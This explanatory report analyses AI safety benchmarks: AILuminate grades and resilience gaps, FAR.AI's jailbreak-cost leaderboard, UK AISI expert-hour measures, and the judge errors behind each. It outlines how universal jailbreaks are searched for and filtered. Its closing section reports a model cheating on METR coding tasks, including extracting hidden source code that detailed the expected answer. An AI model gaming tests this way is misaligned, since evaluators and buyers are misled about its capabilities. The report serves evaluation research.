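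Models with strong safeguards are the hardest to check because they produce so few real successes. At a true rate of 2%, an evaluator would need about 5,000 responses to find 100 successes. Having people review only the responses the judge flagged takes less work and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't show how many successes the judge missed. To estimate that, people also need to label a random sample of the responses the judge passed as safe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to combine a small number of human labels with a much larger number of judge verdicts.

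The corrected rate is less precise than the original. If the second system in the earlier example scores 0.60 on 100 requests, the 95% margin on that score is about 10 points. Correcting it with 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures gives a corrected rate of 50%, with a margin of about 18 points. Testing 1,000 requests instead would reduce the margin to about 10 points. More requests would then help very little, and the evaluator would need more human labels to get the margin much below 9 points.

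## Grading models against a reference: MLCommons AILuminate

AILuminate grades AI models from Poor to Excellent by how rarely they give harmful responses. MLCommons, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and academics, tests every model on the same prompts with the same judge and compares each result with a reference model's. This removes several of the differences that make attack success rates from separate papers hard to compare. The AILuminate safety benchmark uses ordinary harmful requests. A draft companion, the Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5, repeats such requests with jailbreaks added.

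### From responses to grades

Version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe, covers twelve hazard categories in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy.
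- Contextual hazards, which are harmless in some products: sexual content and specialised advice.

The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who has a basic idea of how to mislead a model. None imitates an expert attacker, who would get substantially more harmful responses.

Several AI models act as judges and together label a response "violating" if it breaks MLCommons' written standard. MLCommons keeps the judges and the method of combining their verdicts secret, because a developer could otherwise use the same judges as a filter and get a perfect score without making its model perfectly safe. MLCommons also tuned the judges to miss as few violating responses as possible, so they raise more false alarms.

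A model's score is the percentage of its responses that are violating, so lower is better. Most grades depend on how that compares with the reference:

relative score = model's violating rate ÷ reference model's violating rate

| Grade | Rule | Violating rate in the Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violating rate of 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Relative score of 0.5 or less | 0.1% to 7.7% |
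| Good | Relative score between 0.5 and 1.5 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | Relative score from 1.5 to just under 3 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | Relative score of 3 or more | 46.3% or more |

The percentages in the last column come from *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, MLCommons' results page for the draft benchmark. They imply that the benchmark's reference model had a violating rate of about 15.4%.

For the safety benchmark, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. At least two open models of this size therefore always earn Good or better.

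Each hazard category also gets its own grade, which buyers need because a good result in one category can offset a bad one in another in the overall grade. A model that gave a violating response to every prompt about indiscriminate weapons and to no others would have an overall violating rate of one in twelve, or 8.3%. That would be graded Good at the cut-offs in the table. The overall score also counts legal advice without a disclaimer as heavily as help with building a weapon.

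### When the reference changes

If the reference model's violating rate fell from 15.4% to 10%, the cut-offs between Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor would fall to 5%, 15% and 30%. A model with a violating rate of 20% would drop from Good to Fair, and one with 40% would drop from Fair to Poor, although neither had changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect small open models to become safer over time, and they intend the grades to become harder to earn as that happens.

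Changing the reference cannot reverse the order of two models, because the method divides both scores by the same number. The method therefore avoids the rank reversals that affect win rates and min-max normalisation. But a grade of Good may not mean the same thing from year to year. MLCommons requires developers who publish their results to state the benchmark version, and to describe results from retired versions as "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making".

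The cut-off for Excellent is fixed at 0.1%, regardless of the reference. Ghosh and colleagues set it well beyond what current models achieve, to encourage progress. It also requires a very accurate judge, since a perfectly safe model would miss the grade if the judge wrongly flagged more than one response in a thousand.

Dividing a model's score by the reference's does not cancel out false alarms, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that they have much less effect on the other grades because they raise the reference's score too. If a model's true violating rate is 1% and the reference's is 4%, the relative score is 0.25 and the grade should be Very Good. If the judge also flags 10% of safe responses, the measured rates become 10.9% and 13.6%, the relative score rises to 0.8, and the model gets only a Good. False alarms push every model's relative score towards 1, so the grades understate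 the differences between models.

### The Jailbreak Benchmark and the resilience gap

For the Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's practice set. They sent each prompt to a model unmodified, then again after rewriting it with each of a set of publicly known jailbreak tactics. The same judge and the same cut-offs applied to both rounds. The resilience gap is the difference between the two results:

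resilience gap = % of responses safe without attack − % safe under attack

The researchers tested 39 open-weight text models. On average, 79.9% of responses were safe without attack and 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 points, so the share of violating responses roughly doubled. Every model scored lower under attack, and most also dropped a grade.

| Change in grade under attack | Models |
|---|---|
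| None | 4 |
| Down one grade | 29 |
| Down two grades, from Good to Poor | 5 |
| Down two grades, from Very Good to Fair | 1 |

No model earned Excellent in either round. Three earned Very Good without attack, but none did better than Good under attack. One of those three fell to Fair, so the other two must have fallen to Good. Four models kept their original grade, and they are the only others that could have earned Good under attack. So between two and six models earned Good under attack, and at least 33 of the 39 earned Fair or Poor.

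The grade changes also partly show how widely the gaps vary between models. The five models that fell from Good to Poor went from a violating rate of at most 23.1% to at least 46.3%, so each had a gap of at least 23 points. The model that fell from Very Good to Fair had a gap of at least 15 points. A fall of one grade is less informative, because a model could go from Good to Fair with a gap of anywhere from less than one point to almost 39.

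The average gap ranged from 6.4 points for sexual content to 25.7 for hate, and was between 15 and 24 points in each of the other ten hazard categories. Goel and colleagues also tested five models that accept images, using only two tactics. The average gap for these models was 25.3 points, though one of the five did better under attack.

Judge error makes the true size of the gap uncertain. Goel and colleagues used a single AI model as the judge, partly because some of the original judges could not handle the longest attack prompts. They checked it on 921 labelled items, which they had also rewritten with the jailbreak tactics. It missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If those error rates are typical, a measured violating rate of 39.9% under attack corresponds to a true rate of about 19%. On the unmodified prompts, the judge must have wrongly flagged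 a smaller share of safe responses, because it flagged only 20.1% of responses in total. A large part of the average gap could therefore come from the judge making more mistakes on responses to jailbreaks.

### What a gap hides

Even an accurate gap can be misleading when it is used to compare models. Here are two invented systems, graded with the v0.5 cut-offs:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
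| Safe without attack | 98% (Very Good) | 80% (Good) |
| Safe under attack | 88% (Good) | 75% (Fair) |
| Resilience gap | 10 points | 5 points |

P is safer than Q both before and after the attack, even though Q has the smaller gap. Under attack, P gives violating responses 12% of the time and Q 25%. Measuring the change as a ratio makes P look even worse, because its violating responses increase sixfold while Q's increase by a quarter.

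Among the hazard categories, hate had the largest average gap, from 88.9% safe without an attack to 63.2% under attack. Sexual content had the smallest, from 59.3% to 52.9%. The models were still safer on hate under attack than on sexual content without one.

A model that complies with every harmful request has a gap of zero, and so does a model that refuses every one. This matters because Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum gap for each hazard before releasing a system. With a maximum of 8 points, Q would pass and P would fail. A developer could also meet the limit by making its model less safe on ordinary requests. Setting a minimum score under attack would avoid both problems.

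The gap is more useful for tracking one model over time than for comparing different models. If a developer changes a model's safeguards and its score without attack stays the same, a smaller gap means the model has become better at resisting jailbreaks. The score under attack, which the benchmark also reports, is a better guide to how different models behave when someone tries to jailbreak them.

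### Grades or exact scores?

Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for people without technical knowledge who face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. A grade also avoids false precision. With 1,200 prompts, a violating rate of 15% has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points from chance alone, so models with rates of 15.0% and 15.6% are too close to rank, and both would be graded Good.

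Grades exaggerate small differences near a cut-off, though, and hide large ones within a band. In the Jailbreak Benchmark, a model with 277 violating responses to the 1,200 unmodified prompts would be graded Good, and a model with 278 would be graded Fair. Models with violating rates of 8% and 23% would both be graded Good, although the second gives violating responses almost three times as often.

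The cut-offs are also uncertain, because they are multiples of the reference model's measured score. If that score is one point too high, the cut-off between Good and Fair is 1.5 points too high and the one between Fair and Poor is 3 points too high. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a model's margin of error can span more than one grade. Tiers like those based on CAISI's intervals would avoid separating models with nearly equal scores at a fixed cut-off, but they would not show whether any of the models is safe enough.

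A buyer could use the grade as a minimum standard, then use the percentages, with their margins, to help choose among the models that meet it. Publishing only the grade makes the second step impossible.

### How the choice of tactics affects the score

The score under attack is the unweighted average across all tactics. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics caused large falls in safety, while the weakest made almost no difference. All but one of the tactics reduced at least one model's score by more than 30 points. All but one also made at least one model safer than it was without attack. (The paper's text says the reverse, but under its definition of the change, the positive values it cites mean more safe responses.) One explanation the researchers offer is that an attack prompt can confuse a model too much for it to give a harmful answer. A model may therefore look resistant because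 it is not capable enough to follow the attack.

An average can also hide a severe weakness. Suppose a test uses 19 tactics, and a model has a violating rate of 10% on 18 of them and 90% on the last. Its average is 14.2%, which earns a grade of Good, but an attacker who knows the last tactic will succeed nine times out of ten. Scoring each model on the jailbreak that works best against it, as CAISI did, would expose this. Goel and colleagues accept that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and say their grades are not an assessment of risk.

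In February 2026, MLCommons published a new classification of jailbreaks and changed how it plans to choose tactics. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that many benchmarks choose attacks without giving a reason and include too many of the well-publicised kinds. Two organisations can also put the same attack in different categories, which makes their results hard to compare.

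The new system assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on how the attack manipulates the model. Maple and colleagues want future benchmarks to sample evenly across the main kinds of attack and report results separately for each. They also divide attacks into three levels, using the first for published benchmark results and the other two for wider research. MLCommons (2026) adds that evaluators should check the judge's accuracy on each family of attacks, because a judge with high overall accuracy can still regularly fail on one family.

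Sampling evenly across kinds of attack could change a model's grade. Suppose 15 of 19 tactics are variations on one kind of attack and the other four belong to a second, and a model has a violating rate of 10% on the first kind and 60% on the second. Averaging over the tactics gives 20.5%, a grade of Good. Averaging over the two kinds gives 35%, a grade of Fair. The classification prevents an evaluator from accidentally giving one kind of attack most of the weight.

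Equal weights may still not suit every purpose. Goel and colleagues wanted the tactics to represent how people actually attack models, and real attackers probably don't use every kind of attack equally often. A company worried about casual misuse might give more weight to common attacks, while one worried about skilled attackers might care most about the kind its model resists least. The classification also covers only attacks made in a single user message, which leaves out longer conversations and agent hijacking.

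### Why MLCommons published the results without names

The safety benchmark's published results name the systems tested. Ghosh and colleagues included models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them, and companies that sponsored the work could opt to include theirs. The Jailbreak Benchmark lists its 39 models only by number.

MLCommons' policy for benchmarks still in development is to test only open-weight models and report the results anonymously. The draft was meant to test whether the method worked, and Goel and colleagues considered the judge's accuracy too low for a full release. They also wanted to test as many models as possible, starting from the top 100 open-weight models on LMArena. They skipped any model that failed to run and did not make sure that the others worked properly in the benchmark, so a named model could have received a bad grade because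 of a faulty set-up.

They kept the tactics secret for a different reason, to avoid helping attackers before developers had time to respond. They privately told the owners of the tested systems about the attacks.

Leaving the models unnamed was reasonable for a draft with these weaknesses, but buyers cannot use the results to choose a model. Outsiders also cannot check whether the models that did well on this benchmark do well on other jailbreak tests, which would help show whether it measures general resistance or only resistance to its own tactics.

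Goel and colleagues planned to release version 1.0, with public scores and a hidden set of prompts, in the first quarter of 2026. The February classification contained no new scores, and MLCommons said it was not a benchmark release. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft with anonymous results, and it appears not to have released a later version that names models.

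## Ranking models by the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ranks named models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) presented the first results in July. The method estimates the budget needed to reach a fixed level of success, whereas an attack success rate measures success at a fixed budget.

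| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | From 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

### How FAR.AI searched

Each candidate combines several jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possible ones. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, chose another 500 that seemed likely to work.

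The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful aim, and the other half ask for technical information that has little legitimate use, without giving a reason. Including both kinds avoids a weakness of CAISI's hacking requests, all of which stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. Timm and colleagues also asked each model whether the requests were harmful, and only one of the 1,440 answers was no. Outside experts, however, thought some of the chemistry and explosives requests could have legitimate uses.

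Running every candidate on every request would take 540,000 prompts per model. To save money, the researchers filtered the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The filter should discard few good candidates. A candidate that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, compared with about 0.5% for one that works on 10%.

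The researchers tested the models through each company's paid online service, with its safeguards on. In the first stage, they ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting made the two strongest models slightly easier targets.

### Random search and expert guidance

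About 6.3% of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok, and about 1.8% were for Gemini. The 95% intervals are roughly 5% to 8% and 1% to 3%, so the order of these two models is unlikely to be due to which candidates the researchers happened to draw.

Of the expert's candidates, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Someone choosing at random would have to try about 16 candidates on Grok or 56 on Gemini to find one that works, but someone with the expert's experience would need one or two on Grok and two or three on Gemini. The published costs therefore apply to an attacker with good software but no skill. The two searches tended to succeed on the same combinations of domain and vulnerable model, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations.

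FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two counts, giving 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini. These totals are not very meaningful because they depend on how many candidates of each kind FAR.AI chose to test. With 1,000 expert-guided candidates instead of 500, both totals would have nearly doubled.

### From a count to a dollar figure

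The costs of $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the random search cost a total of about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who picks candidates at random and tests each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on about a hundred and stops if it works on 75%. The expected cost is:

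cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s, where s is the share of candidates that pass the quick test. If 10% pass, the average is 17.5. The full test uses 103 attempts because the researchers calculate that this is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

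The expected number of candidates an attacker must try is the size of the pool divided by the number that work. If 10 out of 1,000 work, that is about 100. The researchers give less credit to borderline candidates, so one that only just reaches 75% counts for little more than a third as much as one that reaches 90%.

The last term corrects for jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. The overlap between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. For ten candidates that work equally well, the correction is 1 if they share no techniques, 5.5 if each pair has an overlap of 0.5, and 10 if all ten are identical, since the attacker then effectively has only one jailbreak to find.

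This correction seems to overstate the modeled attacker's cost. An attacker who picks at random from the same pool is as likely to hit one of ten near-duplicates as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. The correction is more relevant to developers, who can probably fix ten near-duplicates with one change.

The full formula gives these costs for the two vulnerable models:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
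|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini in every domain where either has a universal jailbreak, but the order of the domains depends on how the cost is calculated. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per universal jailbreak. Under the full formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok has any. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks are near-duplicates or barely reach 75%, both of which the formula discounts. If SpaceXAI fixed the cheapest domain first, it would start with cyber using the average but leave it until last using the full formula.

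Timm and colleagues tested whether their assumptions affect the order of the models. They varied the size of the quick test, the threshold and the strictness of the full test, and also considered an attacker who skips the quick test. Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, and the other two models always cost more.

The size of the gap is much less stable. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold difference compares Grok's average of $58 with a lower bound from the full formula. When the full formula is used for both, the lower bound is 87 times Grok's cost in its median domain and 36 times Gemini's. For an attacker who skips the quick test, the ratios fall to about 15 and 4. The researchers call safeguards weak if a jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate if it costs up to $5,000 and strong above that. Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate against an attacker who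 uses the quick test, at $581, and strong against one who skips it, at $6,200.

### What zero successes can show

If a model has no universal jailbreaks in the sample, dividing by the number found gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues report a lower bound instead. If a share r of all possible candidates worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random ones would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when r is 0.3%, so they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 candidates work. An attacker would then have to try at least 334 candidates on average.

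This is a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

The bound also depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tested. If it had tested 10,000 without success, the bound would be ten times higher, although the model would be no safer.

The $14,200 bound is hard to explain. The formula uses each model's own price per attempt, so the bound should differ between models, yet it is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. It is also the same for the attacker who skips the quick test and so makes many more attempts. This suggests the researchers used one common ceiling. That ceiling may be several times too high for Grok, because FAR.AI spent less than $4 per random candidate on Grok across all five domains, and 334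 candidates at that price would cost about $1,300.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore tied for first place. The results would look the same even if one cost $20,000 to jailbreak this way and the other $2 million. The test also cannot measure further progress by either developer. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra cannot get a better score on this test because Sol already scored zero.

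The tie matters less for FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a pass-or-fail test based on the same attacks. To pass, a model must have safeguards that stop known or easily discovered combinations of these techniques from reliably producing harmful help. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail. FAR.AI treats failure as proof that a model lacks defences other companies already use, but it does not treat a pass as proof of security.

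### The effect of API prices

The dollar cost of a jailbreak depends partly on what the developer charges, so a developer could move up the ranking by raising its prices. According to F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $0.87 per million tokens of output and Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak and wrote answers of the same length, Opus would look about 29 times as secure.

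In the July results, prices had only a small effect. The random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, and the average cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times as high for Gemini. The rest of the difference came from FAR.AI spending about 1.4 times as much on testing Gemini. Ranking the models by the number of jailbreaks would give the same order. But if FAR.AI added cheap open-weight models, it would be safer to rank by the number of candidates an attacker has to try.

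The best argument for including price is that it is an obstacle for attackers, but neither $58 nor $278 would stop someone seriously planning an attack with explosives. The formula leaves out skill, time and the risk of losing an account, which probably matter more. FAR.AI cautions that its figures assume an attacker who already has its software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what anyone would pay.

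### What the 75% threshold hides

A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak only if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%). Suppose one model has 20 jailbreaks that each work on 70% of requests, and another has a single jailbreak that works on 80%. The first model would tie for first place with Claude Fable 5, although most attackers would find it easier to exploit than the second.

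The threshold suits an attacker who needs help with many different steps. Someone who needs the answer to one question can use a much less reliable jailbreak, or none. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, including one about biology, a domain in which it had no universal jailbreaks. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with one request, and Claude Fable 5 with none. A difference of one request is too small to break the tie between Sol and Fable, especially since Sol's one compliance could be a false positive from the judge.

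The models rank in the same order at any threshold between 60% and 90%. The cost falls as the threshold rises, even though a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find, because it takes fewer attempts to confirm. Under the researchers' formula, the full test needs 103 attempts at a threshold of 75% and 25 at 90%. The dollar figure is therefore partly the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works.

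### Jailbreaks the judge missed

GPT-5.4 mini was the judge and scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. A response counted as a successful jailbreak only if it passed all three checks. People labelled 600 responses to measure the judge's errors. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

These errors make the threshold much stricter than it looks. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every candidate, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to get a measured rate of 75%:

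0.764 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75

In biology, the judge missed a third of true jailbreaks and had no false positives. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average and usually fail the test. This could help explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models.

There is also evidence that the biology safeguards really are stronger. Without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked most biology requests before the model could answer, including more than 80% of those sent to Grok and at least 97% of those sent to Gemini. Gemini's system blocked none of the requests about cyber, explosives, or radiological and nuclear threats. The judge may also miss fewer successes when a jailbreak is very effective, because the answers are likely to be more detailed. Both explanations are probably partly right, but Grok's and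 Gemini's biology results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect the order of the models. This is convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3, because the judge missed nearly the same share of jailbreaks on each, 24.7% and 23.0%. No miss rate could be calculated for the models at the top, because the labelled sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks from them. It included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a jailbreak in the final labels. The first reviewers had counted five of GPT-5.5's responses as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed, but a second review, done without seeing the earlier labels, reversed all five. The sample contained no responses from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

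The labels still give some reassurance about the models with no recorded jailbreaks. If none of 100 random responses is harmful, the true share of harmful responses is probably below 3%, so the judge is unlikely to have missed dozens of universal jailbreaks on Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It could have missed one or two, because the sample might not include any responses to them.

The judge also did not check whether harmful answers were correct. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a draft system for rating individual jailbreaks that gives more attention to their consequences. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

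- how much capability the attacker gains beyond what is already available
- how many kinds of cyberattack the jailbreak works for
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

FAR.AI's cost metric mostly measures the last of these. The Forum treats the first as the most important, because a cheap jailbreak does little harm if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

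FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found at least about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. The random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall.

Grok 4.5 is therefore the less secure version by total count in the random search. A regulator mainly concerned about biological weapons could still reasonably prefer it, but someone worried about hacking or explosives would have no reason to. Adding up the domains weights biology and cyber jailbreaks equally, which is a choice, though FAR.AI never states it as one.

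The improvement in biology is unlikely to be due to chance if the ten jailbreaks were independent. But if they were variations on one idea, SpaceXAI may have fixed only one weakness.

Grok 4.5 also scores below its predecessor on an outside measure. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gives each model a security score called CASI. In August, Grok 4.5 had the lowest score on F5's leaderboard, at 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3 and 98.01 for Claude Fable 5. F5 and FAR.AI agree on both Grok and Fable, which makes it less likely that FAR.AI's ranking is a product of its particular attacks. But CASI is also a single number, so it would not reveal an improvement limited to biology.

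### Attacks that adapt to the model

All of FAR.AI's attacks are fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's responses, because running them against every model and request would cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the omission matters most at the top of the ranking. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one.

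Models that resist simple attacks about equally well can differ under more persistent ones. In the Cisco tests by Conley and Chang, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same single-turn attack success rate (2.19% for Claude), but Claude's multi-turn rate of 11.16% was less than half of GPT-5.4's. The multi-turn gap is about 2.5 standard errors, again counting each conversation as one observation. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

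GPT-5.5 is a clearer example. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for it with either search. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that experts at UK AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. At an assumed $200 an hour, that time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200 lower bound for models with no successes. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, and UK AISI could not check the final version, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. Even so, the $14,200 lower bound clearly does not apply to every method of jailbreaking.

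UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before its launch. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model), reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. Even at $1 per hour, that search would have cost well over a hundred times what FAR.AI spent on its random search of either Grok or Gemini.

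### Measuring expert hours

UK AISI instead records how long experts take to develop a universal jailbreak. This measure includes adaptive attacks and can still separate models when every attack in a fixed set fails. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

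The difference is probably the same one that Davies, of UK AISI, describes in *State of Jailbreaks* as an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies also reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put much of their effort into biology, so the time it takes to jailbreak a model for biological misuse is weak evidence of how strong its other safeguards are.

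Hours of expert work are a better measure than API fees of the effort a skilled attacker would need. But they depend on who the experts are, what access they have and what they learned from earlier models. If UK AISI's experts improve each year, a later model could have better safeguards and still take the same number of hours to jailbreak. GPT-5.5 took six hours and an earlier model took seven, but this does not show that OpenAI's safeguards are weaker, because the tests may have covered different requests and the experts had more experience when they tested GPT-5.5.

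Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose each time comes from a single search and the experts are as likely to succeed in one hour as in any other. The times for two equally secure models would then differ by a factor of two or more in two out of three comparisons, and by a factor of 40 or more about once in 20. Real searches are probably less random, since experts build on what they have already tried, so the 40-fold difference is good evidence of an improvement. A difference between three hours and six would not be enough to rank two models.

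Evaluators could reduce the role of luck by giving several teams the same time limit and reporting every result, including failed searches. With three one-person teams and a 20-hour limit, testing one model would take at most 60 hours of expert time per domain. That is practical for the few models on which a cheap automated search finds nothing, which are the models FAR.AI's ranking cannot separate.

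## Counting failures: cheating and unauthorised actions

Models can also cheat on a task or take unauthorised actions without anyone trying to jailbreak them. A model that cheats on a capability test may get a score it hasn't earned, which affects its ranking. Evaluators can also rank models by how often these failures occur.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

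According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits to the results a curve of how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

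| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours". A leaderboard that counted Sol's cheating as failure would therefore rank Mythos Preview first, while one that used either of the other rules for Sol would rank Sol first.

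None of these orders is reliable. The first two intervals both include 16 hours, and Mythos Preview's figure is a minimum, so its true horizon could be above 71 hours. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so the fairest comparison is probably Sol's 11.3 hours against Mythos Preview's minimum of 16. Changing the rule for Sol alone would favour Sol, because any cheating by Mythos Preview would still count as failure. METR does not consider any of Sol's three figures a robust measurement.

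### Why the treatment of cheating matters so much

Cheating has a large effect on the time horizon when it occurs on the longest tasks. Suppose a model's estimate depends mainly on ten runs of eight-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats in four and fails three. Suppose also that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The horizon is then the task length multiplied by the odds of success:

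| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Successes to failures | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3 to 7 | 3.4 hours |
| Discarded | 3 to 3 | 8 hours |
| Successes | 7 to 3 | 18.7 hours |

Four runs change the estimate more than fivefold. The last figure is also longer than any task in the example, so it relies on the curve continuing in the same way beyond the evidence. Sol's estimates of 71 and 270 hours rely on this too.

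Counting cheating as failure suits a buyer, who has no use for a program that passes its tests only because the model found the answers. But this rule can underestimate what a model can do, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. That matters more to a regulator assessing whether a model is dangerous.

Discarding runs in which a model cheated makes sense only if cheating is unrelated to task difficulty. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, discarding those runs removes many of its failures and makes it look more capable. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

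A score that counts cheating as success measures how well a model can pass by any means. That ability is useful to measure, particularly in hacking, but it differs from the ability to write the software the task asked for.

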